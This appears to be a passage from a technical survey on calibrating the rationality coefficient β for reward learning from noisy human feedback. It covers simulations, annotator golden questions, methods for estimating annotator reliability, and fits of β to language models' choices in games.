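Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner, which used the fitted β, with one that assumed β = 1 and one that knew the true β. They scored each by its regret, scaled so that 0 means the learner did as well as if it had known the true reward and 1 means it did no better than moving at random. When people were very noisy, the learner with the fitted β had much lower regret than the one that assumed 1, and about the same as the one that knew the true value. The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average.

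These simulations can't show that β transfers, because each simulated person had the same β on every reward by design. They show that 20 responses are enough to estimate β and that a good estimate helps. The hidden reward was always the same size as the calibration rewards, because the squares of each reward's four numbers had to add up to one. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a learner could skip calibration and estimate β from choices on the unknown reward, by averaging over the rewards the person might have. The fixed size makes this possible, because choices alone determine only the product of β and the reward.

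### Why a β that is too high does more harm

Assuming β = 1 raised regret a lot when people were noisier than that value implies, but hardly at all when they were more precise. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with three propositions, one each about people who never err, the learner's confidence, and mistakes.

Their claim that the true reward is a best-fitting explanation for a person who never errs, whatever β the learner assumes, is too strong. If the person prefers A to B by 2 points, a learner with β = 0.69 gives that choice a probability of 80% under the true reward and 98% under a reward with a gap of 6 points, so the false reward fits better. But with two options and any β above 0, rewards that rank the options correctly fit an errorless choice better than rewards that rank them wrongly, so a learner that assumes too low a β will still learn which option is better.

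According to the confidence proposition, the learner becomes more certain of its inferences as the assumed β rises, until it treats every choice as a hard constraint.

This certainty can mislead the learner when the person makes a mistake. If the chosen option is worth g points less than the best one, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × g). For a 4-point mistake, this limit is 67% at β = 0.1, 6% at β = 0.69 and 0.03% at β = 2. A learner that assumes a high β will therefore accept almost any reward that makes the mistake a sensible choice.

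For example, suppose a learner considers two rewards equally likely, a true one and a false one, and a person answers five questions. In four of them, the person's choice is 2 points better under the true reward and half a point worse under the false one. In the fifth, the person slips and picks an option that is 4 points worse under the true reward, while the false reward makes the two options equal. The learner's conclusion depends on β:

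| β the learner assumes | Probability it gives the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.01% |

If the person's β is 0.5, a learner that assumes β = 0.2 gives slightly less probability to the right answer, while one that assumes β = 2 gives fairly high probability to the wrong one. This may be why the learner in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did best on scarce data when it assumed a β that was too low.

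Underestimating β did worse than fitting it when Ghosal and colleagues scored how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, instead of how well the learner behaved. So if a researcher doubts that a calibrated β will transfer, rounding it down seems sensible for a learner that only has to pick a good option, but it is a mistake for one that has to compare a preference with a price, because halving β doubles the inferred difference in reward.

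### Simulated people with consistent biases

Real mistakes often follow a pattern, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who apply the logit rule, with β = 1, to distorted values. Short-sighted people give later rewards too little weight. People with an "extremal" bias judge a route mainly by its most rewarding moment. Optimists overestimate the probability of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimate it.

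The learner fitted the ordinary logit rule, which doesn't model these biases. For demonstrations, the fitted β gave lower regret than β = 1 with short-sighted people and with the extremal bias, but not with optimists. With people who were both short-sighted and extremal, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons but made little difference for stop commands.

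Unlike the earlier simulations, these test transfer, because the β that best describes a biased person on a particular reward isn't set in advance. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β for each candidate reward and measured how much it varied. It was nearly the same for every reward when people were short-sighted, but it varied more for optimists, so a β calibrated on one reward described them less well on another. This is probably because short-sightedness distorts every reward in a similar way, while an optimist's mistakes depend on where the high rewards are.

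However, a researcher could find the same β on every calibration reward and still fail to recover the hidden one. For extremely short-sighted people, β hardly varied and the logit rule described their behaviour well, yet the learner with the fitted β still did worse than the one that knew about the bias. Their behaviour was about equally far from the predictions for every candidate reward, so it didn't help identify the true one.

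### Seven people and five rewards

In the user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 used the same kind of grid. Each gave 5 demonstrations and 5 comparisons for each of five rewards, completing all 25 demonstrations first. For each person and reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the person's responses on the other four rewards and used it to infer the held-out reward, which gave 35 tests. They fitted a separate β for each feedback type.

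They deliberately made demonstrations hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and anyone who didn't press a key kept sliding in the same direction. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed both routes and the number of steps each took on each colour. The screen always showed each colour's value, so comparing routes largely meant multiplying and adding.

A learner that used the fitted β did better than one that assumed β = 1 on demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not significantly better on comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The fitted β helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five results, from five fits that shared most of their data, so these p-values overstate the evidence if the tests treated the 35 results as independent.

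The study shows that a β from four rewards is useful on a fifth, for the same person, grid, interface and session. Two features make the result weaker than it looks as evidence of transfer:

- The rival was β = 1. On a task designed to make people slip, a rough estimate that is somewhere below 1 could beat it. All five rewards were known, so the same data would allow a stricter check, which is to fit β to each reward separately and see how far the five values differ.
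- Participants earned $20 an hour whatever they scored. A flat fee fails Smith's saliency condition, so the numbers on the screen told people what to aim for but gave them no money for reaching it.

The study doesn't test a new interface, different stakes or a reward that people hold themselves, all of which matter when someone calibrates on a game and then asks people about summaries. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the limitation about rewards, writing that their calibration assumes "we can 'incept' a calibration reward function into a human's head". They leave open how to estimate β without giving people a reward function.

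### Carrying a way of choosing into a new setting

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did change the setting between two tasks with known rewards. They taught people to choose as the learning algorithm assumes, rather than measuring how people choose. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, gaining and losing points. One group learned to prefer the clip in which the vehicle collected more points, while another learned to prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far each move fell short of the best available one. The two rules can disagree, for example when a vehicle picks up coins while driving away from a large prize.

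With ten people in each group and 50 pairs of clips each, both lessons worked when the test used the same grid. In a second experiment, people had the same training and then compared clips of a spaceship in a new grid with different rewards, which they also learned beforehand. Only the lesson about points carried over, and people who had learned it followed the rule significantly more closely than a control group without the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the lesson about decisions didn't carry over because people were tired, since that rule is harder to apply and those who had learned it reported more trouble focusing.

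Before scoring each rule, the researchers multiplied the reward by whichever constant made the choices most probable, which has the same effect as refitting β. The experiment therefore tests whether people's way of judging carried over, but not whether β did. Still, β can be stable only if the way of judging is stable. If people add up points on the calibration task but look at decisions on the target task, β multiplies a different quantity in each.

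People in a new setting may also still be learning what its options are worth. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person. An observer who knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee recovering how much better it is.

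An observer can recover the sizes of the rewards if the person follows the logit rule and their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. The observer looks for the rewards that would produce the observed choice frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works when the observer knows β. The observer could estimate β from a calibration task, but watching the person for longer wouldn't make up for a wrong estimate.

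### A separate β for each feedback type

People in the user study were almost flawless on comparisons but error-prone on demonstrations, so one β could not have described both. The difference also affects which questions a learner should ask. Ghosal and colleagues find that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations for very noisy people, even if β is the same for both types of feedback, and that demonstrations are more informative for precise people.

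Suppose a person can take ten routes. One is worth 2 points if they like red tiles and −2 if they like blue ones, another is the reverse, and the other eight are worth nothing either way. With β = 0.69, the person demonstrates one of the two revealing routes only 35% of the time. If the learner instead asks them to compare those two routes, every answer is informative, and 94% of the answers are right. Comparisons are less useful when there are many things the person might care about, because the learner may ask about two routes that the person finds equally good, whereas a precise person's demonstration shows what matters to them.

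Using the wrong β can therefore make a learner choose worse questions as well as misinterpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop commands and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and the correct values helped mainly by improving its choice of questions. In another simulation, the learner assumed β = 10 for a person whose values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the correct values helped more with interpreting the answers to questions than with choosing them.

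Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, built an interface for collecting several types of feedback from the same person, and suggested calibrating estimates of feedback quality against a known reward. They write that quality might depend on the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training, the person's character and knowledge, and the effort required. If it depends on all of these, a β for comparisons measured on one task is no safer to use on another task than a single β for all feedback types.

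More recent work mostly uses assumed values:

- *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types (2025)* adds a different kind of noise to each type and calls its own model of imperfect demonstrations simplistic.
- *MAVRL (2026)* sets β to 5 for simulated comparisons and gives demonstrations their own value. Its simulated stop commands depend on how much reward the system has lost so far and don't follow the logit rule, so they have no β to calibrate.
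- *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning (2026)* writes the same β into its formulas for all feedback types.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback (2025)* estimates precision and reward together from the feedback. In its model, precision varies with the context and can be negative for someone who tends to prefer the worse answer. The β in the ordinary logit rule can't represent that tendency. This avoids carrying a precision estimate from one task to another, but the learner has to infer both unknowns from the same answers.

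### Recovering a missing payoff from games

Economists' experiments allow the same test on a larger scale, because a researcher can hide one payoff in a published game and estimate it from people's play. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, did this with 12 games that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. Each game has two options per player, and payoffs run from 0 to 22. In each of 108 sessions, eight people played one game for 200 rounds. Noti hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the session's average choices.

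Under quantal response equilibrium, this takes one line of algebra. Suppose Up pays an unknown x if the opponent goes Left and nothing otherwise, and Down always pays 5. Opponents go Left half the time, and players choose Up 20% of the time. The logit rule sets the log-odds equal to β times the payoff gap:

ln(0.2 / 0.8) = β × (0.5x − 5)

With β = 1.05, the solution is x = 7.4. If β were half as large, x would be 4.7. As β goes to infinity, x approaches 10, the payoff that makes the two options equal, as Nash equilibrium requires. The inferred x is sensitive to β partly because x is paid only half the time, so any error in the payoff gap produces an error twice as large in x.

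Noti compared this method with five others:

| Assumption about players | Typical error in points | Estimates within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| They mostly avoid actions they would regret (quantal regret) | 2.32 | 81% |
| They respond to a sample of opponents' past moves | 2.39 | 85% |
| They respond to a sample of their own past payoffs | 2.59 | 85% |
| They adjust towards whatever would have paid more | 2.81 | 82% |
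| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 1.05 | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Allowing for noise clearly helps, since the root-mean-squared error is about a sixth lower for quantal response equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium. But an error of 2.8 points is large when payoffs run from 0 to 22. Noti also limited all estimates to that range, which capped the largest errors. Most estimates were close, but a minority were far off.

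The value 1.05 is the β that best fits the choices in all 12 games, including the game with the missing payoff. One game in 12 probably has little influence on the fit, so this may not inflate the results much, but it means the study recovers payoffs with a β fitted to the same data rather than one estimated elsewhere.

Noti made a fairer test with the quantal regret method, whose parameter plays a similar role. For each of 12 games in turn, she estimated the parameter from the other 11, and the method still had the lowest typical error. This shows that one value can work on an unseen game with the same format, number of rounds and range of payoffs. The 12 estimates averaged 2.64 with a standard deviation of only 0.12, but any two of them shared 10 of their 11 games, so they would have been similar even if the parameter differed between games. β varied much more between experiments that differed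 in format, number of rounds and range of payoffs.

### Learning a person's errors instead of one number

If a driver always turns the wheel half a second late, a low β would only make the learner give the driver's actions less weight, but a researcher who knows about the delay can correct for it.

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, used calibration to learn corrections of this kind with a method they call MIND MELD. In a driving simulator, 34 people watched 12 recorded drives in which a car headed for a goal, often badly. They turned a steering wheel, which didn't control the car, to show what it should have done. A planning program supplied the correct steering at every moment. A neural network then learned a short description of each person's style and used it to adjust their steering towards the correct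 answer.

On a drive held out from training, the adjusted steering was 63% closer to the correct steering than people's actual steering was. The learned descriptions correlated with two habits, turning too far or not far enough and turning too early or too late, with absolute correlations of about 0.7. They did not correlate significantly with driving experience or with any personality trait that Schrum and colleagues measured.

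The held-out drive used the same simulator, steering wheel and type of goal as the calibration drives. Schrum and colleagues explicitly assume that people give corrections in a predictable way across different tasks. They checked a version of this with simulated drivers, whose steering improved by 61% on the calibration drives and 55% on new ones, but the simulated drivers kept the same habits throughout. Schrum and colleagues also point out that the method needs a task with one right answer, because it would treat someone's preference for the scenic route as an error. β has the same problem on matters of taste. Ghosal and colleagues cite the group's 2022 follow-up as a case where calibration worked well.

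Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the whole process by which people choose. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Supervised Reward Inference*. A neural network that imitates planning is trained on the behaviour of many simulated people and the rewards they were pursuing, and learns to predict the behaviour from the reward. The method then infers a new reward by searching for the one that would make the network predict what the person did. It has worked only in small grids.

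Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. They prove that with unlimited data and some technical conditions, no method can do better on average. On the grid benchmark from the 2019 paper, their method matched or beat the earlier method for all six kinds of biased demonstrator, with and without added noise.

In their robot-arm simulations, some demonstrators always reached towards the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The logit rule can't describe this behaviour with any positive β, and a learner that uses it will infer the wrong goal. The network learned the pattern and recovered nearly the right behaviour. It did less well with demonstrators who moved at random much of the time, even though their average error was less strange, because random errors destroy information that consistent errors preserve.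 When gestures only pointed towards a destination, the network could still infer that the robot should pick up an object and put it there. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward.

This flexibility takes far more data than estimating β does. Most of the robot-arm experiments used 1,280 training tasks, with 100 demonstrations and rewards for 10,000 positions per task. In one set of pick-and-place experiments, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when Schwarzer and colleagues cut the training data to 80 tasks and 100 positions per task. Every demonstrator was simulated. Collecting the same data from people would mean giving each of them a known reward to pursue many times over, which Ghosal and colleagues considered hard to do even for a few.

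The proof also assumes that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. This is a stronger version of the transfer assumption, because it requires the whole relation between rewards and behaviour to stay the same. If people behave differently when they pursue a reward of their own, more calibration data won't correct the model.

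## Annotators and language models checked on questions with known answers

Ghosal and colleagues had to give each participant a reward function to pursue before they could estimate β. Companies that collect preference data for language models can use a simpler check. Their paid annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the company hides some comparisons with an agreed right answer, known as golden questions, among the ordinary ones. If β could be estimated from scores on golden questions, every project that uses them would already have a calibration task.

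### What a score on golden questions measures

An annotator who answers 90 of 100 golden questions correctly has odds of 9 to 1. Under the logit rule, these odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is how much more the better response is worth, so β × gap is ln(9), or about 2.2. β is therefore about 2.2 if the gap is 1 point and 0.22 if it is 10 points. An experimenter who pays for choices knows the gap, but a company knows only which response is better, not by how much, so it can estimate the annotator's error rate on those questions but not β.

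The company can still compare annotators who answered the same questions. If one person gets 90% right and another gets 75%, their log-odds are 2.2 and 1.1. If every question has about the same gap, the gap cancels out of the ratio, so the first person is twice as precise as the second.

A reward model's scores don't provide an independent measure of the missing gaps in value between responses. Developers fit reward models to annotators' choices, usually with β left at 1, so the scores already reflect how precise those annotators were. A β of 0.5 measured against such scores means half as precise as the typical annotator, whose own β is still unknown.

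### Golden questions that are easier than the real ones

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies choose golden questions that have a certain answer and look like all the others. If people split evenly on a question, an annotator's answer can't show whether they thought about it. The method runs a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keeps those where the predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of six public datasets, the tenth of predictions that were most certain matched people's choices more than 90% of the time.

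These two recommendations conflict. A reward model is most certain where it sees the largest gap, so the selected questions have the same format as the rest but are easier. Suppose typical annotators choose the better response 98% of the time on the golden questions and 65% of the time on ordinary ones. Someone with half their β has the square root of their odds:

| | Typical annotator | Annotator with half the β |
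|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 98% | 88% |
| Ordinary questions | 65% | 58% |

A company that takes the 88% at face value will treat each of this person's choices as 7-to-1 evidence. But on the ordinary questions, which make up nearly all the data, the odds are only 1.4 to 1.

Some ordinary questions may have no gap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations carry a strong signal when people hold stable preferences, a partial one when their preferences are weak or depend on context, and none when they have no preference about the responses. Golden questions are almost all ones on which people hold stable preferences. When someone has no preference, β × gap is zero for any β, so a high score on the golden questions gives no information about their answers.

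Easy questions also produce perfect scores, for which no finite β fits best. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a proposal for testing language models, avoids this by adding half an answer to both the correct and incorrect counts. With this correction, 20 correct answers out of 20 give log-odds of 3.7 and 300 out of 300 give 6.4, so the estimate for an annotator with a perfect score depends mainly on how many questions they answered.

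Liu and colleagues tested their golden questions with 90 annotators recruited through the website Prolific. Some golden questions came from their method, and others were the kind that surveys often use, such as "Please select the first option". They compared people who answered every golden question correctly with people who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on the remaining questions when the golden questions came from the new method.

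This experiment is evidence that annotators who are careful on easy comparisons also tend to be careful on ordinary ones in the same session, which supports using golden questions to find the better annotators. It doesn't show that β is the same on both kinds of question, because it sorted people into two groups and never estimated a gap.

Annotators may also change their effort in response to the check. Liu and colleagues model a company that pays a bonus when an annotator's estimated effort passes a threshold. If effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging an annotator would shrink exponentially as the company added golden questions. But an annotator who is nearly certain to pass will work a little less hard, until passing is uncertain again. The variance of the test's outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 100 questions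 to 400 leaves 44% of the variance. In this model the annotator's precision depends on the bonus, so a β measured under one payment scheme wouldn't carry over to another. Annotators who can recognise the golden questions might also be careful only on those, so the golden questions need to have the same format as the rest.

### Random answers or errors that depend on the gap

Whether golden questions work as a calibration depends on what kind of errors people make. In one of the two models that Liu and colleagues describe, an annotator answers a fixed share of questions at random and the rest as a fully committed annotator would. In the other, which is the logit rule, β reflects the annotator's commitment. An annotator who is right 90% of the time at a gap of 10 points could fit either, or a mixture like the one in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, with 10% random answers and the logit rule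 otherwise. The predictions separate at other gaps:

| Payoff gap | Logit rule, β = 0.22 | 20% random, otherwise always right | 10% random, otherwise logit with β = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% | 90% | 56% |
| 2 points | 61% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 points | 75% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 points | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 points | 99% | 90% | 95% |

If an annotator's error rate is constant, as in the second column after the gap, the company needs only easy golden questions, because the same 90% applies to every comparison. If errors depend on the gap, the 90% applies only to equally easy questions. Treating a golden-question score as a measure of general reliability therefore assumes constant errors, which is hard to defend for comparisons between two similar pieces of writing.

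Distinguishing these cases takes questions at two levels of difficulty. At a gap of 20 points, nearly all the errors in the last column are random answers, so the company could estimate the share of inattention from very easy questions and then estimate β from harder ones. It would need to know the relative sizes of the gaps, which it could get from the reward model's scores, though the scores wouldn't give the absolute sizes. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that very large errors in games are more common than the logit rule implies, which gives some reason to expect both kinds of error.

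### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several annotators answer the same questions, a company can estimate their reliability without knowing any right answers. Suppose three people make independent errors, and the first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If a and b are two people's accuracies, twice their agreement rate minus one equals (2a − 1) × (2b − 1). The three products here are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so for the first person

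(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

which gives an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the others.

Xi Chen and co-authors published an early method for comparisons, Crowd-BT, in 2013. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score s and is the logit rule with β = 1. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, Crowd-BT adds a reliability η between 0 and 1 for each worker, because the plain model does badly when workers differ in quality. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

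P(worker chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

At η = 0.9 this equals 0.8p + 0.1, the same probability as for someone who answers 20% of questions at random. Crowd-BT is therefore a constant-error model, in which a worker's accuracy never exceeds η, however obvious the question.

Other methods multiply the difference in scores by a precision for each annotator, as the logit rule does. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses both kinds as baselines. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) builds rater quality into a Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to training data for language models. It alternates between inferring the true preferences and estimating each annotator's chance of identifying them, then gives more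 weight in training to judgements that are more consistent.

All these methods can give wrong estimates when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose three equally good annotators are right 95% of the time on half the questions and guess on the other half, so their true accuracy is 72.5%. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall. The formula above, which assumes one accuracy for every question, estimates their accuracy at 82%. Models that give each item its own score correct for much of this error, because a small difference between two items' scores can account for guessing on a hard question.

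The scale of the scores is still arbitrary, so *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* has to normalise it before comparing methods. Agreement between annotators can show that one is three times as precise as another on the questions they shared, but it can't determine the β per point needed to convert a preference into an amount of money.

### Precision that depends on the question

A single precision for each annotator is also too simple if people know more about some subjects than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace β with a function of the annotator and the question:

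P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) × payoff gap))

They mention OpenAI researchers who trained people to judge summaries in different domains, some in Reddit posts and others in CNN articles. Suppose a Reddit specialist has β = 1 on Reddit posts and 0.2 on news articles. When two summaries differ by 2 points, the specialist chooses the better one 88% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% of the time for news articles. If the company calibrated β on Reddit posts, it would infer a gap of 0.4 points between the news summaries instead of 2.

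Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the consequences with four simulated annotators, each with a speciality. β was 1 at the centre of the speciality and fell with distance from it, so questions between two specialities had a low β for everyone. A learning system asked the annotators to compare clips of simulated movement, fitted a reward model to the answers, and trained on that model. The scores are the true reward at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations:

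| How the system chose annotators and questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Annotator with the highest β for the question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β, and comparisons of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β, and similar clips the reward model was unsure about | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Matching questions to experts clearly helps with walking. The evidence for pole balancing is weaker than the averages suggest, because with five runs and such large deviations the improvement is less than two standard errors. The system also received each annotator's true β for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that a company couldn't do this with real people, and leave estimating expertise to future work.

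*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models in which β varies with the type of context and others in which it depends on annotator characteristics such as demographics. These models replace one β with several, and each still has to be estimated with data from its own kind of question. A company could estimate the β for news articles from golden questions about news articles, but not from the βs for Reddit posts.

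### Fitting β to language models

Developers increasingly use language models to produce preference data, and a model can answer thousands of known-payoff questions cheaply. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, show that a β estimated from such answers is hard to interpret. They had seven models play 1,855 games. Their paper corrects an earlier version from March 2026.

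In a bluffing game, each player draws a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims by the opponent to challenge. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. For the five models with usable answers in both games, the fitted values are:

| Model | β per point, bluffing game | β × average payoff range, bluffing game | β per point, prisoner's dilemma |
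|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 2.63 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 1.77 | 0 |

The estimated β was 0, which should mean random choice, but the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. The researchers' payoff formula favoured defection on balance, so no positive β could explain the cooperation. The estimate shows only that the models' very regular behaviour didn't follow that formula.

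The values for the bluffing game have a similar problem, because the payoffs used in the fit differed from the game's known payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun report that their payoff formula came from an earlier description of the game, in which players earned the number they claimed. In the game the models played, the higher claim earned 3 points, and players never earned the number itself.

They also warn that β depends on payoff units. The third column of the table removes the units by multiplying β by the average range of payoffs per decision. The first version of the paper compared the models' values with human estimates, but the corrected version dropped the comparison. Points in these games have no cash value, the payoff formula was only a rough guide to the game, and the fitted β also depends on a setting that people don't have.

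Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. If a model's internal preference between two one-word answers is κ times the payoff gap, then sampling at temperature T gives a rationality coefficient of β = κ/T. At κ = 0.69 and a gap of 2 points, the model picks the better answer 94% of the time at T = 0.5, 80% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) finds that, as expected, the fitted β fell as the temperature rose in a task where a model infers which of two boxes a coloured ball came from.

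The pattern is less reliable in longer answers, where a model writes out its reasoning and temperature affects every step. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran the bluffing game with Claude Haiku at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, and the share of bluffs ranged from 50% to 65% with no trend. They ran ten games at each temperature, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

Further checks suggest that β wasn't measuring responsiveness to payoffs at all. The researchers predicted whether a model would bluff on held-out rounds when its number was 3 or less. The logit rule gave GPT-4o-mini's actual choices a typical probability of 50%, the same as a coin toss. A constant bluffing rate, which ignores the payoffs, gave them 70%. GPT-4o-mini has the highest β in the table, but when β was fitted to this simpler yes-or-no choice, it was about zero for almost every model.

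The second check was wording. Three descriptions of the game kept the payoffs the same:

| Description | GPT-4o-mini, share of bluffs | Claude Haiku, share of bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 8% | 59% |
| Formal description | 67% | 59% |
| Payoffs only | 65% | 58% |

A β calibrated on the original story would not help predict GPT-4o-mini's choices in the other two, even though the payoffs were the same. The cause isn't clear, because the descriptions differed in more than the story. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the others displayed the range of allowed claims each round.

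The audit also found a fault that could affect any calibration of a language model. The program running the games cut off answers after 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). When a model used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, the program recorded a default move without flagging it. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and 78% of the entries for Kimi K2 were empty answers. The first version of the paper had reported a β of 1.10 for that model, but that value reflected the program's default move.

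### One language model on several tasks

Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite a 2025 study in which Jia and colleagues fitted a variant of QRE to 22 language models in 13 games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun suspect that the study's mixed results partly reflect the models' fixed habits, such as a tendency to bluff, because the study did not compare its fit with a constant-rate model or check for empty answers.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fitted β to the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, with about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate in one task and chose between gambles on urns, some with unknown contents, in the other. Temperature had a clear effect on β in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the results for the other two were inconclusive.

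Helzner does not treat a difference in β between the tasks as a measured effect, because the tasks have different numbers of possible outcomes and he had to start the estimation from different assumptions about β in each. He also did not fully know the payoffs in either task, since he was estimating the model's beliefs and values too. He concludes that β is meaningful only for comparisons within one design and isn't a general rationality score.

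The estimate can fail in another way on bandit tasks. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), the β fitted to language models was at the top of its allowed range, about 5, when the options were equally good, because the models stuck to one option. Every run gave nearly the same β, so it couldn't distinguish between runs, and its reliability was close to zero. A β at the ceiling on a task with no better option is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a real difference in payoffs.

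*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's attitude to risk from pairs of options that differ in average payoff and risk. It keeps the temperature at 1 and uses one κ for all the pairs, so it assumes that β is constant across questions. *Same Game, Different Story* proposes testing this kind of assumption by fitting β to two versions of the same game and measuring how much it varies, but reports no results from this test.

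The closest test of transfer is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). It fits a model of decision-making to the choices of three open-weight language models in three games about sharing costs or a common resource. The language models played with scripted partners whose rules they were given, and chose a number from 0 to 10 in every round. The fit estimates β along with a share of random answers, a tendency to repeat the last move, and limits on planning ahead. It also estimates the weights each language model puts on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. These weights sum to one, which fixes the scale of β.

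Abels and colleagues gave each model 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game, repeating each one ten times. Repeats help separate random answers from a low β. If 11% of answers are random, each of the 11 numbers comes up at least 1% of the time, however bad a choice it is, whereas under the logit rule very bad choices almost disappear as β rises.

They find that a model fitted in one game still helps predict choices in the others. This result is for the whole fitted model, including the weights, so it doesn't show that β itself carried over. Weights inferred from 15 separate tests of preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study, didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games.

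The researchers also wrote the reward function into the instructions, which Ghosal and colleagues found hard to do with people. They gave the language models 24 descriptions of what to care about, such as only their own payoff. The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, but the mismatches differed between models and games. Calibrating β this way requires assuming that the model pursued exactly the reward in the prompt. If it didn't, the fit will include some of the difference in its noise estimate.
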